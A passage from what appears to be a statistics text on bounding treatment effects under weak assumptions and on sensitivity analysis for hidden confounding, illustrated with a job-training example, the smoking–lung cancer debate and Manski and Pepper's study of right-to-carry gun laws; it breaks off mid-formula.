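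In the training example that number is 0.30. Under the bivariate probit, the job rate with the course must rise steadily with reluctance, fall steadily or stay constant. Always-takers and compliers have the same rate, so it is constant at 0.70, and the rate without the course is constant at 0.40. The model reproduces every figure in the records exactly, but so does a population in which the ATE is 0.04. The good fit is therefore no evidence for the model's estimate of the never-takers' job rate with the course. That estimate comes entirely from the assumed normal distribution, which economic theory gives no reason to expect.

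Shaikh and Vytlacil keep the thresholds but drop the straight lines and the normal distribution. They still assume that, among equally reluctant people, the hidden influences on employment have the same distribution with and without training. The course must then raise the job rate at every level of reluctance or lower it at every level. The invitation raised the overall job rate from 0.46 to 0.64, so the course raises it at every level. Therefore θ_N is at least 0.40, θ_A is at most 0.70, and the ATE is between 0.18 and 0.44. Monotone response gives the same bounds, but here the analyst learns the direction of the effect from the data instead of assuming it. Kim points out that the assumption about hidden influences fails when people choose treatment according to how much they personally stand to gain.

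For the training course, the modeling assumptions that theory supports raise the lower bound from 0.04 to 0.18, and those made only for convenience reduce the remaining interval to a single point. An analyst can report both results, along with the range for quadratics, so that readers can use the one that matches the shape they accept.

Variables that affect the outcome and vary as if at random can also narrow the range. Han and Yang (2022), in *Sharp Bounds on Treatment Effects for Policy Evaluation*, prefer using them to making shape assumptions, which researchers cannot always justify empirically, because the narrowing then comes from data. Their study of American health insurance shows why extrapolating from compliers is risky. Private insurance increased doctor visits most among never-takers, the people who faced the highest cost of insurance and whose coverage the instrument did not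 change.

The organisers of the training course could collect such data by sending a random group a more generous invitation, with travel expenses paid. Suppose this raised participation to 90% by drawing in the less reluctant half of the never-takers. Straight lines predict that 70% of these newcomers would have jobs after the course, quadratics allow anything from 32% to 86%, and curves of any shape allow anything from 0 to 100%. If only 25% of the newcomers found jobs, the organisers would learn, before making the course compulsory, that both the straight line and the quadratic were wrong.

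## Bound the effect when hidden confounding is limited

Many studies have no random invitation or other credible instrument, so the analyst has only records of who took the treatment and each person's outcome. In the training example, those records imply an ATE of 0.30 if selection is exogenous, and anywhere from −0.35 to 0.65 with no assumption about selection. Most people who know the course would probably believe something in between, that trained and untrained people differ in hidden ways, but only to a limited extent.

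A *confounder* is a characteristic that influences both the outcome and who takes the treatment. The exogenous selection assumption rules out hidden confounders, meaning ones that nobody recorded. *Sensitivity analysis* instead assumes that hidden confounding is no stronger than a limit the analyst sets with a number, the *sensitivity parameter*. Each value of the parameter gives an identified set. The analyst can raise the limit step by step to see how fast this set widens and when a conclusion fails.

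### Smoking, lung cancer and a hypothetical gene

By the late 1950s, several large studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, the statistician Ronald Fisher agreed that the first findings deserved further investigation, but complained that later studies had mostly repeated the same kind of observation. Repetition could not rule out his suggestion that an unmeasured gene made people both inclined to smoke and prone to lung cancer.

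Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), granted that such a gene might exist and asked how common it would have to be. Let f₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and f₀ the share of non-smokers who do, and suppose that smoking is harmless. If only carriers developed lung cancer, the smokers' rate would be f₁/f₀ times the non-smokers' rate. The two rates would be closer together if some non-carriers also developed it, so f₁/f₀ must be at least as large as the ratio of the cancer rates. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, which they thought implausible. That would be impossible if more than one non-smoker in nine carried the gene, because the share among smokers would then exceed 100%.

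Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, note that Fisher was partly right. Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and, directly, lung cancer. But at a given level of smoking, people with two copies have only about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of people with none, far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

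Cornfield changed the question from whether a hidden cause existed to how strong it would have to be to explain the observed association. Later methods differ mainly in how they measure that strength.

### A limit on the odds of treatment

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In 2006 the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a limit on how far hidden characteristics can change a person's odds of taking the treatment. Let X stand for the measured characteristics and U for the hidden ones. Tan's *marginal sensitivity model* requires that

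$$
\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{P(D=1\mid X,U)\,/\,P(D=0\mid X,U)}{P(D=1\mid X)\,/\,P(D=0\mid X)} \le \Lambda ,
$$

where Λ is at least 1. When Λ is 1, knowing the hidden characteristics would not change anyone's odds, so there is no hidden confounding. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, note that U can stand for any number of characteristics. The model also does not limit how strongly they affect the outcome. In Tan's own version U is the potential outcome itself, so Λ caps the ratio between the odds of training given the potential outcome and the odds overall.

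The training example has no measured characteristics apart from participation, and half of the population trained, so the overall odds of training are 1. With Λ = 2, the odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1 whatever a person's job prospects. The people who would be jobless after taking the course are the jobless participants, who make up 15% of the population, and an unknown number of non-participants. Since the odds of training in this group are at least 1 to 2, it contains at most two non-participants for each participant. These non-participants make up at most 30% of the population, or 60% of all non-participants. At least 40% of non-participants would therefore have jobs after the course, so a is at least 0.40.

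Now consider the people who would be jobless without the course. The jobless non-participants make up 30% of the population, so this group must also contain participants amounting to at least 15% of the population, or 30% of all participants. Hence b is at most 0.70, and the smallest ATE is 0.15 + 0.5(0.40 − 0.70) = 0. For any Λ and a yes-or-no outcome, the same steps give

$$
\max\!\left\{\tfrac{m_1}{\Lambda},\; 1-\Lambda(1-m_1)\right\} \le a \le \min\!\left\{\Lambda m_1,\; 1-\tfrac{1-m_1}{\Lambda}\right\},
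$$

where m₁ is the participants' job rate, 0.70. The limits for b are the same with the non-participants' rate of 0.40 in place of m₁.

| Λ | a | b | ATE | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.267 to 0.60 | 0.125 to 0.417 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.233 to 0.90 | 0.133 to 0.80 | −0.133 to 0.533 | 0.667 |
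| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.35 to 0.65 | 1.00 |

The *breakdown point* of a conclusion is the smallest violation of an assumption at which the conclusion no longer holds. For the conclusion that the course helps on average, it is Λ = 2. At that point the data fit the familiar population in which the course does nothing and the whole raw difference comes from who signed up. In that population, 7 in 11 of the people who would have jobs with or without the course took it, compared with 1 in 3 of those who would be jobless either way. A sceptic who says that the course is useless has to believe that job prospects and participation are at least this strongly associated.

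The breakdown point depends on the conclusion. The claim that the course raises the job rate by at least 10 percentage points fails at a Λ of about 1.6, while the claim that it raises the rate by less than 60 points holds until Λ reaches 7. Evidence from earlier periods or from trials can help an analyst decide which values of Λ are plausible, and some analysts prefer to put a probability distribution over Λ.

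A breakdown point is useful only if it covers every way the conclusion could fail. Economists often report *Oster's delta*, which measures how strong omitted variables would have to be to bring an effect to zero. Masten and Poirier (2022) found that a much smaller value of delta can reverse the effect's sign, because a set of possible effects can contain negative values without containing zero. A large delta may therefore look reassuring even when the sign is fragile. Tan's model avoids this problem because its identified set is an interval that contains the original estimate and grows with Λ, so it reaches zero before any negative value.

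### Using measured characteristics to tighten the interval

Suppose the records also include age. Half the population is older and half younger, and half of each age group trained. Among older people, 90% of participants and 60% of the others have jobs. Among younger people, the rates are 50% and 20%. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%, and the raw difference is 0.30 in each age group.

Age therefore makes no difference to the estimate under exogenous selection, but it narrows the interval. With Λ = 2 within each age group, a is at least 0.80 for older people and 0.25 for younger people, an average of 0.525. By the same formula, b is at most 0.80 for older people and 0.40 for younger people, an average of 0.60. The smallest possible ATE rises from zero to 0.15 + 0.5(0.525 − 0.60) = 0.1125. Hidden characteristics can affect the result less because age already accounts for some of the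 differences in job prospects.

In 2019, Qingyuan Zhao, Dylan Small and Bhaswar Bhattacharya published the best-known method for calculating bounds in Tan's model, but it does not use all of this information. It estimates the mean of Y(1) by *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each treated person by the inverse of their chance of treatment. Treated people who were unlikely to get the treatment therefore stand in for the many like them who did not get it. The method lets each person's chance vary as far as Λ permits and takes the largest and smallest weighted averages as the bounds.

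Dorn and Guo showed that some of the chances of treatment this allows contradict the data. In their example, half of the people at every value of a measured characteristic get the treatment. With Λ = 2, the method permits a chance of one third for everyone below the average on that characteristic and two thirds for everyone above it. If those were the true chances, two thirds of the people above the average would have been treated, but only half were in the data. The sharp bounds on the mean of Y(1) in this example are −0.27 and 0.27. The older bounds are wider by a factor that grows with the spread of the characteristic. With a standard deviation of 3, they extend to at least about −0.85 and 0.85.

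The true chances must satisfy infinitely many conditions, because the weighted treated people have to match the population on every measured characteristic and every combination of them. Dorn and Guo proved that it is enough for the weights to reproduce the population average of one predicted quantity, a quantile of the outcome given the measured characteristics. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. The upper bound uses the quantile at Λ/(1 + Λ), or two thirds when Λ is 2, and the lower bound uses the one at 1/(1 + Λ). A badly predicted quantile makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. The statistical guarantees apply only to continuous outcomes such as wages, although the formulas for the sharp bounds also hold for yes-or-no outcomes.

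A low breakdown point is hard to interpret when the bounds are not sharp. If the interval includes zero at a small Λ, the finding may be fragile, or the bounds may be wider than the data and assumptions require.

### Rosenbaum's model for matched pairs

Researchers often match each treated person with an untreated person who has the same measured characteristics. If there were no hidden confounding, either member of a pair would have been equally likely to be the treated one, as if someone had tossed a coin. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a model in 1987 that lets the coin be biased. The odds of treatment for the two members may differ by a factor of at most Γ, so the chance π that a given member is the treated one satisfies

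$$
\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \le \pi \le \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma} .
$$

The analyst tests the hypothesis that the treatment affected nobody. Under that hypothesis, each person's outcome would have been the same with or without treatment, so chance decides only which member of each pair took the treatment. The probability that the treated member has the better outcome is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). Using this probability for every pair gives the worst-case p-value, the highest probability of a result at least as favourable to the treatment as the one observed.

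In the training example, an analyst could pair participants with non-participants at random, since there is nothing to match on. In 100 typical pairs, there would be 42 where only the participant has a job and 12 where only the non-participant does. If Γ is 1, the probability that at least 42 of these 54 pairs favour the participant is less than 1 in 10,000. It rises to about 0.05 if Γ is 2 and nearly 0.4 if Γ is 3. With unlimited pairs, 7 in 9 of those with different outcomes would favour the participant, which is exactly the share that a Γ of 3.5 allows.

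Real findings can lose significance at a much smaller Γ. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) analyses matched earnings data from an American job-training programme. The p-value is 0.002 at Γ = 1 and rises above 0.05 at about Γ = 1.23, where hidden confounding could give one member of a pair up to a 55% chance of being the one treated.

The Γ of 3.5 and the Λ of 2 describe the same population. Tan's model compares each person's odds of training with the overall odds, while Rosenbaum's compares two people's odds with each other, and one of them can be above the overall odds while the other is below. In the population where the course does nothing, the odds of training are 1.75 for people who would have jobs and 0.5 for people who would not. These differ by a factor of 3.5, but each is within a factor of 2 of the overall odds of 1.

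Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026) explain in *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* that Rosenbaum's limit can also bound an average effect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, Γ caps the ratio between the two groups' odds of that outcome under the same treatment. With Γ = 2, the ATE in the training example lies between 0.134 and 0.437, a narrower range than with Λ = 2. Shen and colleagues warn that such a range may not be sharp, because the two counterfactual means may not be able to take their extreme values together.

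Like Λ, Γ limits only the link between the hidden characteristics and the treatment. Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed in 2009 how to bring in the link with the outcome as well. Take a pair in which one person has a hidden trait and the other lacks it. The person with the trait is T times as likely to be the one who trains, and R times as likely to be the one with the better outcome if neither trains. The person who trains has the better outcome if the trait leads to both or to neither, so the odds of this are

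$$
\Gamma = \frac{TR+1}{T+R} .
$$

A Γ of 3.5 therefore corresponds to a trait that makes a person 5 times as likely to be the one who trains and 11 times as likely to have the better outcome. Frazier, Heng and Zhou (2026) point out in *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* that T falls to Γ as R grows without limit, so Γ on its own describes a hidden trait that almost determines the outcome.

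### The E-value

Epidemiologists often report a *risk ratio*, the outcome's frequency among the treated divided by its frequency among the untreated. In the training example, it is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele derived a limit on the risk ratio that a confounder can produce when the treatment has no effect. Let R_D be how many times as common the confounder is among the treated, and R_Y how many times as common the outcome is among people with the confounder. The observed risk ratio can be no larger than

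$$
\frac{R_D R_Y}{R_D + R_Y - 1} .
$$

Cornfield's argument is the extreme case in which nobody without the gene develops cancer, so R_Y is infinite and the limit equals R_D. If the treatment does have an effect, dividing the observed risk ratio by the same expression gives a lower bound on the true ratio. For example, if R_D and R_Y are both at most 2, hidden confounding can inflate the training course's risk ratio by a factor of at most 4/3, so the true ratio is at least 1.31.

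The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, summarises the limit in one number. If a confounder explains away the whole risk ratio RR, at least one of R_D and R_Y has to be as large as

$$
\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} .
$$

For the training course, the E-value is 1.75 + √1.3125 = 2.90. One confounder just strong enough to explain away the whole association would be a trait that every participant has and about 35% of the others have, with a job rate of 70% among people with the trait and 24% among people without it. For the smoking data that E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn published in 1958, the risk ratio is 10.73 and the E-value is 20.95, or 15.52 at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

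The E-value of 2.90 and the breakdown point of 2 measure different things, so the larger E-value does not mean that the finding is more robust. The breakdown point shows how closely hidden characteristics would have to be linked with participation if they could determine the outcome completely. The E-value shows how strong a confounder's links with participation and with jobs would have to be if the two links were equal. A confounder that determined the outcome completely would only have to be 1.75 times as common among participants as among nonparticipants. The scales also differ, since Λ compares odds with the average odds and the E-value compares frequencies between groups. Tan's model gives an interval for the ATE at every value of Λ, whereas the E-value gives only the point at which the risk ratio could be entirely spurious.

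### Confounding as a share of variation

Ratios suit yes-or-no outcomes. For other outcomes, researchers commonly estimate the effect by linear regression, controlling for the measured characteristics. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises the well-known formula for the bias from leaving out a variable as the confounder's impact times its imbalance. For a yes-or-no trait, the impact is how much the trait changes the outcome, and the imbalance is how much more common the trait is among the treated. In the training example, a trait that raises the job rate by 50 percentage points and is 60 points more common among participants would produce the whole difference of 0.30.

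Few people can say how much an unnamed confounder changes an outcome in its own units, so Cinelli and Hazlett rewrote the formula in terms of *partial R²*. This is the share of the variation left over after accounting for the measured variables that a further variable would explain. If the hidden confounders explain a share R²_D of the remaining variation in treatment and a share R²_Y of the remaining variation in the outcome, the bias is

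$$
|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_D}{1-R^2_D}} \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the remaining outcome}}{\text{standard deviation of the remaining treatment}} .
$$

The formula is exact for one confounder. For several confounders that together explain the same shares, it gives the largest bias they could cause, even if they act non-linearly.

The *robustness value* is the share at which the estimate would fall to zero if the confounders explained equal shares of treatment and outcome. An analyst can calculate it from an ordinary regression table. Let f be the t-value of the treatment coefficient divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. Then

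$$
RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right) .
$$

In the training example, the robustness value is 27%. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in jobs would need to explain only 9% of the variation in participation. According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), a confounder whose link to the outcome is weaker than the robustness value has to make up for it with a stronger link to the treatment, and vice versa. A weak link to either one therefore doesn't rule a confounder out.

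| Measure | What it describes | Value at which the course could have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's Λ | How far hidden characteristics move a person's odds of training from the overall odds | 2 |
| Rosenbaum's Γ | How far two people's odds of training differ | 3.5 |
| E-value | Risk ratios of a confounder equally linked to training and to jobs | 2.90 |
| Robustness value | Share of variation explained, equal for training and for jobs | 27% |

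Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate the method with a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, which government forces and allied militias attacked in 2003 and 2004. On a scale of support for peace from 0 to 1, people injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher than others from the same village. The bombing was crude, so injury within a village may have been close to random, except that the militias targeted women for sexual violence. The regression therefore controls for village and sex. The robustness value is 13.9% for reducing the estimate to zero and 7.6% for making it statistically insignificant.

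To judge these figures, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett use sex as a benchmark in *sensemakr*. They calculate that a confounder as strong as sex would explain at most 12.5% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 0.9% of the remaining variation in injury, and would lower the estimate to 0.075. One three times as strong would lower it to 0.03, which is no longer significant. A confounder only a fifth as strong as village would turn the estimate negative. They think it unlikely that anything within a village could matter that much, since some villages suffered far worse attacks than others and village explains most of the differences in attitudes. The statistics don't settle this, so a reader who knows Darfur could reasonably disagree.

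Many researchers had already used benchmarks informally, estimating how strongly a measured variable relates to treatment and outcome and then assuming that a hidden one was no stronger. Cinelli and Hazlett showed that this can mislead even when the hidden variable is unrelated to the measured one. Because both variables influence who gets treated, they become related among people with the same treatment. In a regression that controls for treatment, the measured variable's apparent link to the outcome therefore includes part of the hidden one's. Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds correct for this.

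No correction can justify comparing unmeasured variables with measured ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that measured variables may provide no information about the bias from unmeasured ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that researchers can define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables in many ways, and that each definition leads to a different robustness check.

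### When is the required confounding plausible?

Formal sensitivity analysis used to be rare. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that set out a strategy for estimating causal effects without a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. The E-value has changed this in epidemiology, where many studies now report it routinely. John Ioannidis and colleagues criticised this practice in 2019. Because the E-value depends only on the risk ratio, critics say it adds no information, and an author can report it without considering which confounders might exist.

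*A First Course in Causal Inference* accepts part of this. E-values are not comparable across studies, because any two studies with the same risk ratio have the same E-value, even if one controlled for 20 characteristics and the other for none. But the textbook argues that the E-value still has a definite meaning, as the strength a confounder would need to explain away the association. The E-value also shows how confounding could explain an association that a very large sample estimates precisely. In American birth records, mothers aged 35 or over had about 1.31 times the risk of a premature birth. The E-value is 1.94 for the estimate and 1.91 for the lower confidence limit, so sampling error hardly matters. But a confounder associated with both maternal age and premature birth by risk ratios of about 2 could account for the whole association, and judging whether one exists requires knowledge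 of pregnancy that the E-value does not provide.

Zhang and Small propose an even simpler analysis that a reader can do from a published confidence interval. If the interval for an effect runs from l to h and l is above zero, the evidence of an effect disappears only if hidden factors would have made the treated group's outcomes better than the control group's by at least l without the treatment. In the training example, with a sample of 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36, so participants would need to have been at least 24 percentage points more likely than nonparticipants to find work without the training. Zhang and Small applied the method to four well-known studies and found that the amount of hidden confounding needed to remove the evidence of an effect varied widely.

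| Study | Finding, with 95% interval | What hidden factors must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Medium caffeine intake in pregnancy (1987) | 2.3 times the risk of low birth weight (1.1 to 5.2) | 1.1 times the risk |
| Loss of a spouse or child in a car crash (1987) | 21 points more likely to feel persistently low years later (6 to 41) | 6 points |
| Smoking 20 or more cigarettes a day (1964) | 9.2 times the lung cancer death rate (5.0 to 18.3) | 5 times the rate |
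| Vitamin C for terminal cancer (1976) | 160 more days of survival (100 to 220) | 100 days |

The amount of confounding needed to explain away these findings does not show which of them are true. A little would explain away the caffeine result, and Zhang and Small suggest that cocaine use, which the study had not measured, might have been enough. In a later trial, pregnant women who switched to decaffeinated coffee had babies of about the same weight as women who kept drinking ordinary coffee. Only slightly more confounding would explain away the bereavement result, but that study included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash. Being hit by someone else's car is close to random, so even a gap of 6 points between the bereaved and their matched controls is hard to attribute to anything but the bereavement.

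The vitamin C result, from a study co-authored by the chemist Linus Pauling, looked much stronger. But the study had matched patients on age, sex and type of tumour, not on how far the disease had spread. An official of the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the disease than the controls. Measuring survival from an earlier point could easily add 100 days, and randomised trials later found no benefit.

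When the absolute figure is hard to judge, Zhang and Small suggest comparing it with a measured factor. In one study, sisters who had lost a sibling completed 0.52 fewer years of education than others (0.34 to 0.70 fewer). The researchers had not recorded whether the dead sibling was disabled, and disability might have affected both the death and the sister's schooling. A yes-or-no factor can't bias the estimate by more than its own effect on schooling, because its imbalance between the groups cannot exceed 100 percentage points. If disability affects schooling no more than having a mother who gave birth as a teenager, which is associated with 0.23 fewer years, it cannot explain the whole difference. Sampling error makes the comparison inconclusive, since the teenage-birth figure could be as large as 0.38 and the difference between the sisters as small as 0.34.

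Zhang and Small go too far when they say that a reader who makes such a comparison successfully should be confident that the association is causal. The comparison covers only one named factor. It also relies on the coefficient of a measured variable in a regression that omits the hidden variable, and Cinelli and Hazlett warn about this kind of informal benchmark.

### Several outcomes and a single parameter

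Many matched studies look at several outcomes of one treatment. The organisers of the training course might record participants' health as well as their jobs and ask whether the course improved either. Standard methods use one Γ for all outcomes and look for a single pattern of hidden characteristics that could explain all the results together. This can make the findings look less sensitive to hidden confounding than they are. For example, suppose the participant in a pair has a job and the other person does not, but the other person is healthier. A hidden characteristic that explains away the benefit for jobs must make the participant more likely to train, while one that explains away the benefit for health must make the other person more likely to train. No single characteristic can do both in this pair, so the combined findings seem harder to dismiss.

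The two outcomes may have different confounders, such as contacts in local firms for jobs and a chronic illness for health. A single confounder, such as age, may also affect them to different degrees. Frazier and colleagues call this *confounding heterogeneity* and show that the single-Γ approach may understate how sensitive a conclusion is to hidden confounding. For a shared confounder, their model has one parameter for its link with the treatment and another for its link with each outcome. They adapt three existing tests to the new models and prove that the tests keep the false positive rate at the chosen level in large samples. They also find that the strength of the evidence can vary with the pattern of confounding across outcomes, even when the overall magnitude of confounding is the same.

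The drawback is that the organisers would have to choose more limits, three for two outcomes with a shared confounder. Even one limit is hard to defend, which is the main complaint against E-values. A simpler option is to analyse each outcome separately, with its own limit, and require stronger evidence from each to allow for the number of tests. Each outcome can then have its own confounder, but real effects are harder to detect.

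## Set the size of the allowed departure from evidence

An analyst who reports an interval for Λ = 2 has to explain why hidden characteristics could not change the odds of treatment by more than a factor of 2. Reporting a breakdown point instead leaves readers to judge whether a departure of that size is plausible. This judgment is easier when there is a record of how far an assumption has failed in the past. Manski and Pepper used such a record in their study of American gun laws, looking at how much crime rates had differed between states and years before any law could have affected them.

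### Three estimates from four murder rates

A *right-to-carry law* requires a state to issue a permit to carry a concealed handgun to anyone who meets basic criteria. Theory does not predict whether these laws raise or lower crime, because the possibility that victims may be armed could deter criminals or make encounters deadlier. The economist John Lott reported in 2000 that the laws reduced violent crime by 5 to 8%. In 2011, Abhay Aneja, John Donohue and Alexandria Zhang made seemingly minor changes to Lott's data and model and found a negligible effect on murder and an increase of 20 to 30% in other violent crimes. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) also found that the estimates vary substantially with the modelling assumptions.

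Manski and Pepper (2015), in *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, explain the disagreement with a small example. Virginia passed a right-to-carry law in 1989, and neighbouring Maryland did not.

| Murders per 100,000 residents | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 7.75 | 8.81 |
| Maryland | 9.63 | 11.55 |

The effect of the law on Virginia's murder rate in 1990 is the observed rate, 8.81, minus the rate Virginia would have had without the law. Nobody can observe that second rate, but researchers have three standard ways to estimate it.

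| Assumption about Virginia without the law | Its murder rate in 1990 | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as in 1988 | 7.75 | +1.06 |
| Same rate as Maryland in 1990 | 11.55 | −2.74 |
| Same change since 1988 as in Maryland | 7.75 + 1.92 = 9.67 | −0.86 |

Economists call the calculation in the last row *difference-in-differences*, and the assumption behind it *parallel trends*. The three estimates differ in size and sign, so at most one of the assumptions can be exactly true. Researchers often defend such assumptions as approximations. Manski and Pepper object that these researchers calculate as if the assumptions were exact and rarely say how good the approximation has to be.

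### Replacing equalities with limits

*Bounded-variation assumptions* replace each equality with a limit on the difference. Suppose that without the law, Virginia's murder rate in 1990 would have been within 2 of its 1988 rate. It would then have been between 5.75 and 9.75, so the effect of the law is between −0.94 and 3.06. If the rate would instead have been within 3 of Maryland's, it would have been between 8.55 and 14.55, so the effect is between −5.74 and 0.26. Relaxing parallel trends works the same way. If the change in Virginia could have differed from the change in Maryland by up to 1, the effect is between −1.86 and 0.14.

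Each interval is centered on the estimate from the exact assumption, so the breakdown point for the sign is the absolute value of that estimate. The law raised the murder rate if the rate would have changed by less than 1.06 in two years without it. The law lowered the murder rate if, without it, the two states' rates would have differed by less than 2.74, or if the changes in their rates would have differed by less than 0.86.

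An analyst can also impose two limits together. With a time limit T and an interstate limit S, Virginia's rate without the law satisfies

$$
\max(11.55 - S,\; 7.75 - T) \;\le\; Y(0) \;\le\; \min(11.55 + S,\; 7.75 + T).
$$

If both limits are 2, the rate is between 9.55 and 9.75 and the effect is between −0.94 and −0.74. The 2015 working paper gives a single value of −1.2 for this case because it rounds the murder rates to 8 and 12 before calculating.

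This narrow interval depends heavily on how the analyst divides the allowance between the two limits, so choosing them by intuition would in effect determine the answer. With a time limit of 1 and an interstate limit of 3, the interval is just as narrow and lies above zero, from 0.06 to 0.26. In both cases the limits add up to 4, barely more than the 3.80 difference between Virginia's rate in 1988 and Maryland's in 1990, so they can both hold only if Virginia's counterfactual rate falls in a small range. Limits that add up to less than 3.80 leave no possible value for that rate.

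### Limits from the years before the law

Neither state had a right-to-carry law before 1989, so their earlier murder rates show how far each exact assumption was off without one. Between 1987 and 1988, Virginia's rate rose from 7.36 to 7.75, a change of 0.39. Maryland's rose from 9.55 to 9.63, so the two changes differed by 0.31. The gap between the states in 1988 was 1.88. Manski and Pepper repeated these calculations for every pair of adjacent years from 1970 to 1988 and used the largest value of each kind as the limit. They also recorded the 75th percentile of the difference between the two states' changes.

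| Limit, per 100,000 residents | Change from year to year | Gap between states | Difference between changes | Same, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 39 | 324 | 60 | 34 |
| Robbery | 30 | 292 | 55 | 27 |
| Burglary | 206 | 496 | 136 | 67 |
| Larceny | 410 | 775 | 175 | 93 |

For murder in 1990, Manski and Pepper combined the time limit of 2.0 with the interstate limit of 2.7, and assumed that Virginia's rate without the law would not have exceeded Maryland's. Virginia's rate without the law would then have been between 8.85 and 9.75, so the law lowered the murder rate by between 0.04 and 0.94. This range excludes zero only because the gap between the states in 1990, 2.74, was slightly wider than the widest gap in the previous 19 years. By 2006 the gap was about 4.5, and the same method gives a reduction of at least 1.8. A rise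 in Maryland's murder rate for reasons unrelated to Virginia's law could produce the same figures.

For other crimes, most of the intervals from this pair of limits included zero. The exceptions were increases in rape and assault in some years, and decreases in car theft, burglary and larceny, especially after 2000.

### Why the limit for burglary failed

Virginia's burglary rate fell from 813 per 100,000 in 1988 to 395 in 2005. If the rate without the law could have changed by at most 206 over those years, it would have been at least 607 in 2005, so the law appears to have prevented at least 212 burglaries per 100,000. But in Maryland, which had no such law, the rate fell from 1,175 to 644 over the same years, a drop of 531, which is more than two and a half times the limit.

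The limit is based on changes from one year to the next, but Manski and Pepper applied it to a gap of 17 years. They concede that a limit of 206 may be sensible for 1989 but is hard to defend for 2005. That limit would have been too small whenever crime fell steadily for a long time, whatever caused the fall.

Parallel trends accounts for the wider fall in crime by assuming that, without the law, Virginia's rate would have fallen by as much as Maryland's, to 282. The law then appears to have raised burglary by about 112. If the two states' changes without the law could differ by up to 136, the effect is between −24 and 248. This interval does not overlap with the one from the time and interstate limits, so at least one set of limits is wrong.

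With the full limits on the difference between changes, nearly all the intervals except those for larceny included zero. Manski and Pepper therefore tried an intermediate set of assumptions. They lowered the limit to the upper quartile and kept the assumption that Virginia's rate would not have exceeded Maryland's. They also assumed that, without the law, Virginia's crime rates would have been at or above their 1988 levels until 1996 and at or below them from 1999.

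| Crime | Effect of the law in 1995 | Effect in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | At least 14% lower | At least 12% lower |
| Rape | At least 6% lower | At least 47% higher |
| Aggravated assault | Direction unknown | At least 8% higher |
| Robbery | At least 37% lower | At least 3% higher |
| Burglary | No value fits the limits | At least 13% higher |
| Larceny | At least 13% lower | Direction unknown |

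These results are more definite because the limit is tighter, but the states exceeded that limit in about a quarter of the comparisons before 1989, when neither had a law. Manski and Pepper read the change of sign between 1995 and 2005 as evidence that the law's effects varied over time. Another explanation is that Maryland had a larger crime wave. Its crime rates rose faster than Virginia's in the 1980s and fell faster from the mid-1990s, which would make Virginia's law look helpful at first and harmful later even if it did nothing.

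The published article, Manski and Pepper (2018), also concludes that right-to-carry laws raise some crimes, lower others, and have effects on still others that change over time. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, reach a more definite conclusion. They compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of other states, and found that violent crime was 13 to 15% higher than in the mix ten years after adoption. For Virginia in 1999, ten years after its law, the middle course implies that the law increased rape and assault and reduced murder, with an unclear effect on robbery. Since assaults far outnumber murders, the two studies largely agree about that year.

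All these comparisons assume that a law in one state does not affect crime in another. Donohue, Cai and colleagues, in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, estimate that the laws increase gun theft by 50% in large cities. If some guns stolen in Virginia ended up in Maryland, Maryland's murder rate would no longer show what happens without a law. The record from before 1989 could not reveal this problem, because no law had yet had any effect.

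### Limits that accumulate over time

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turned limits of this kind into a general method for difference-in-differences studies. Researchers usually test whether the trends of the treated and comparison groups differed before the treatment, and assume exactly parallel trends if they find no significant difference. When the data are noisy, such a test can easily miss a difference that matters. Rambachan and Roth use the earlier differences to limit how large the later ones can be. They also allow for sampling error, which Manski and Pepper left out because they treated the states as the whole population of interest.

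Let δ_t be how much more the treated group's outcome would have changed than the comparison group's between the last period before treatment, numbered 0, and period t, if nobody had been treated. Under parallel trends, δ_t is zero in every later period. The *relative magnitudes* restriction allows it to grow in each period by at most a multiple M̄ of the largest change seen before the treatment:

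$$
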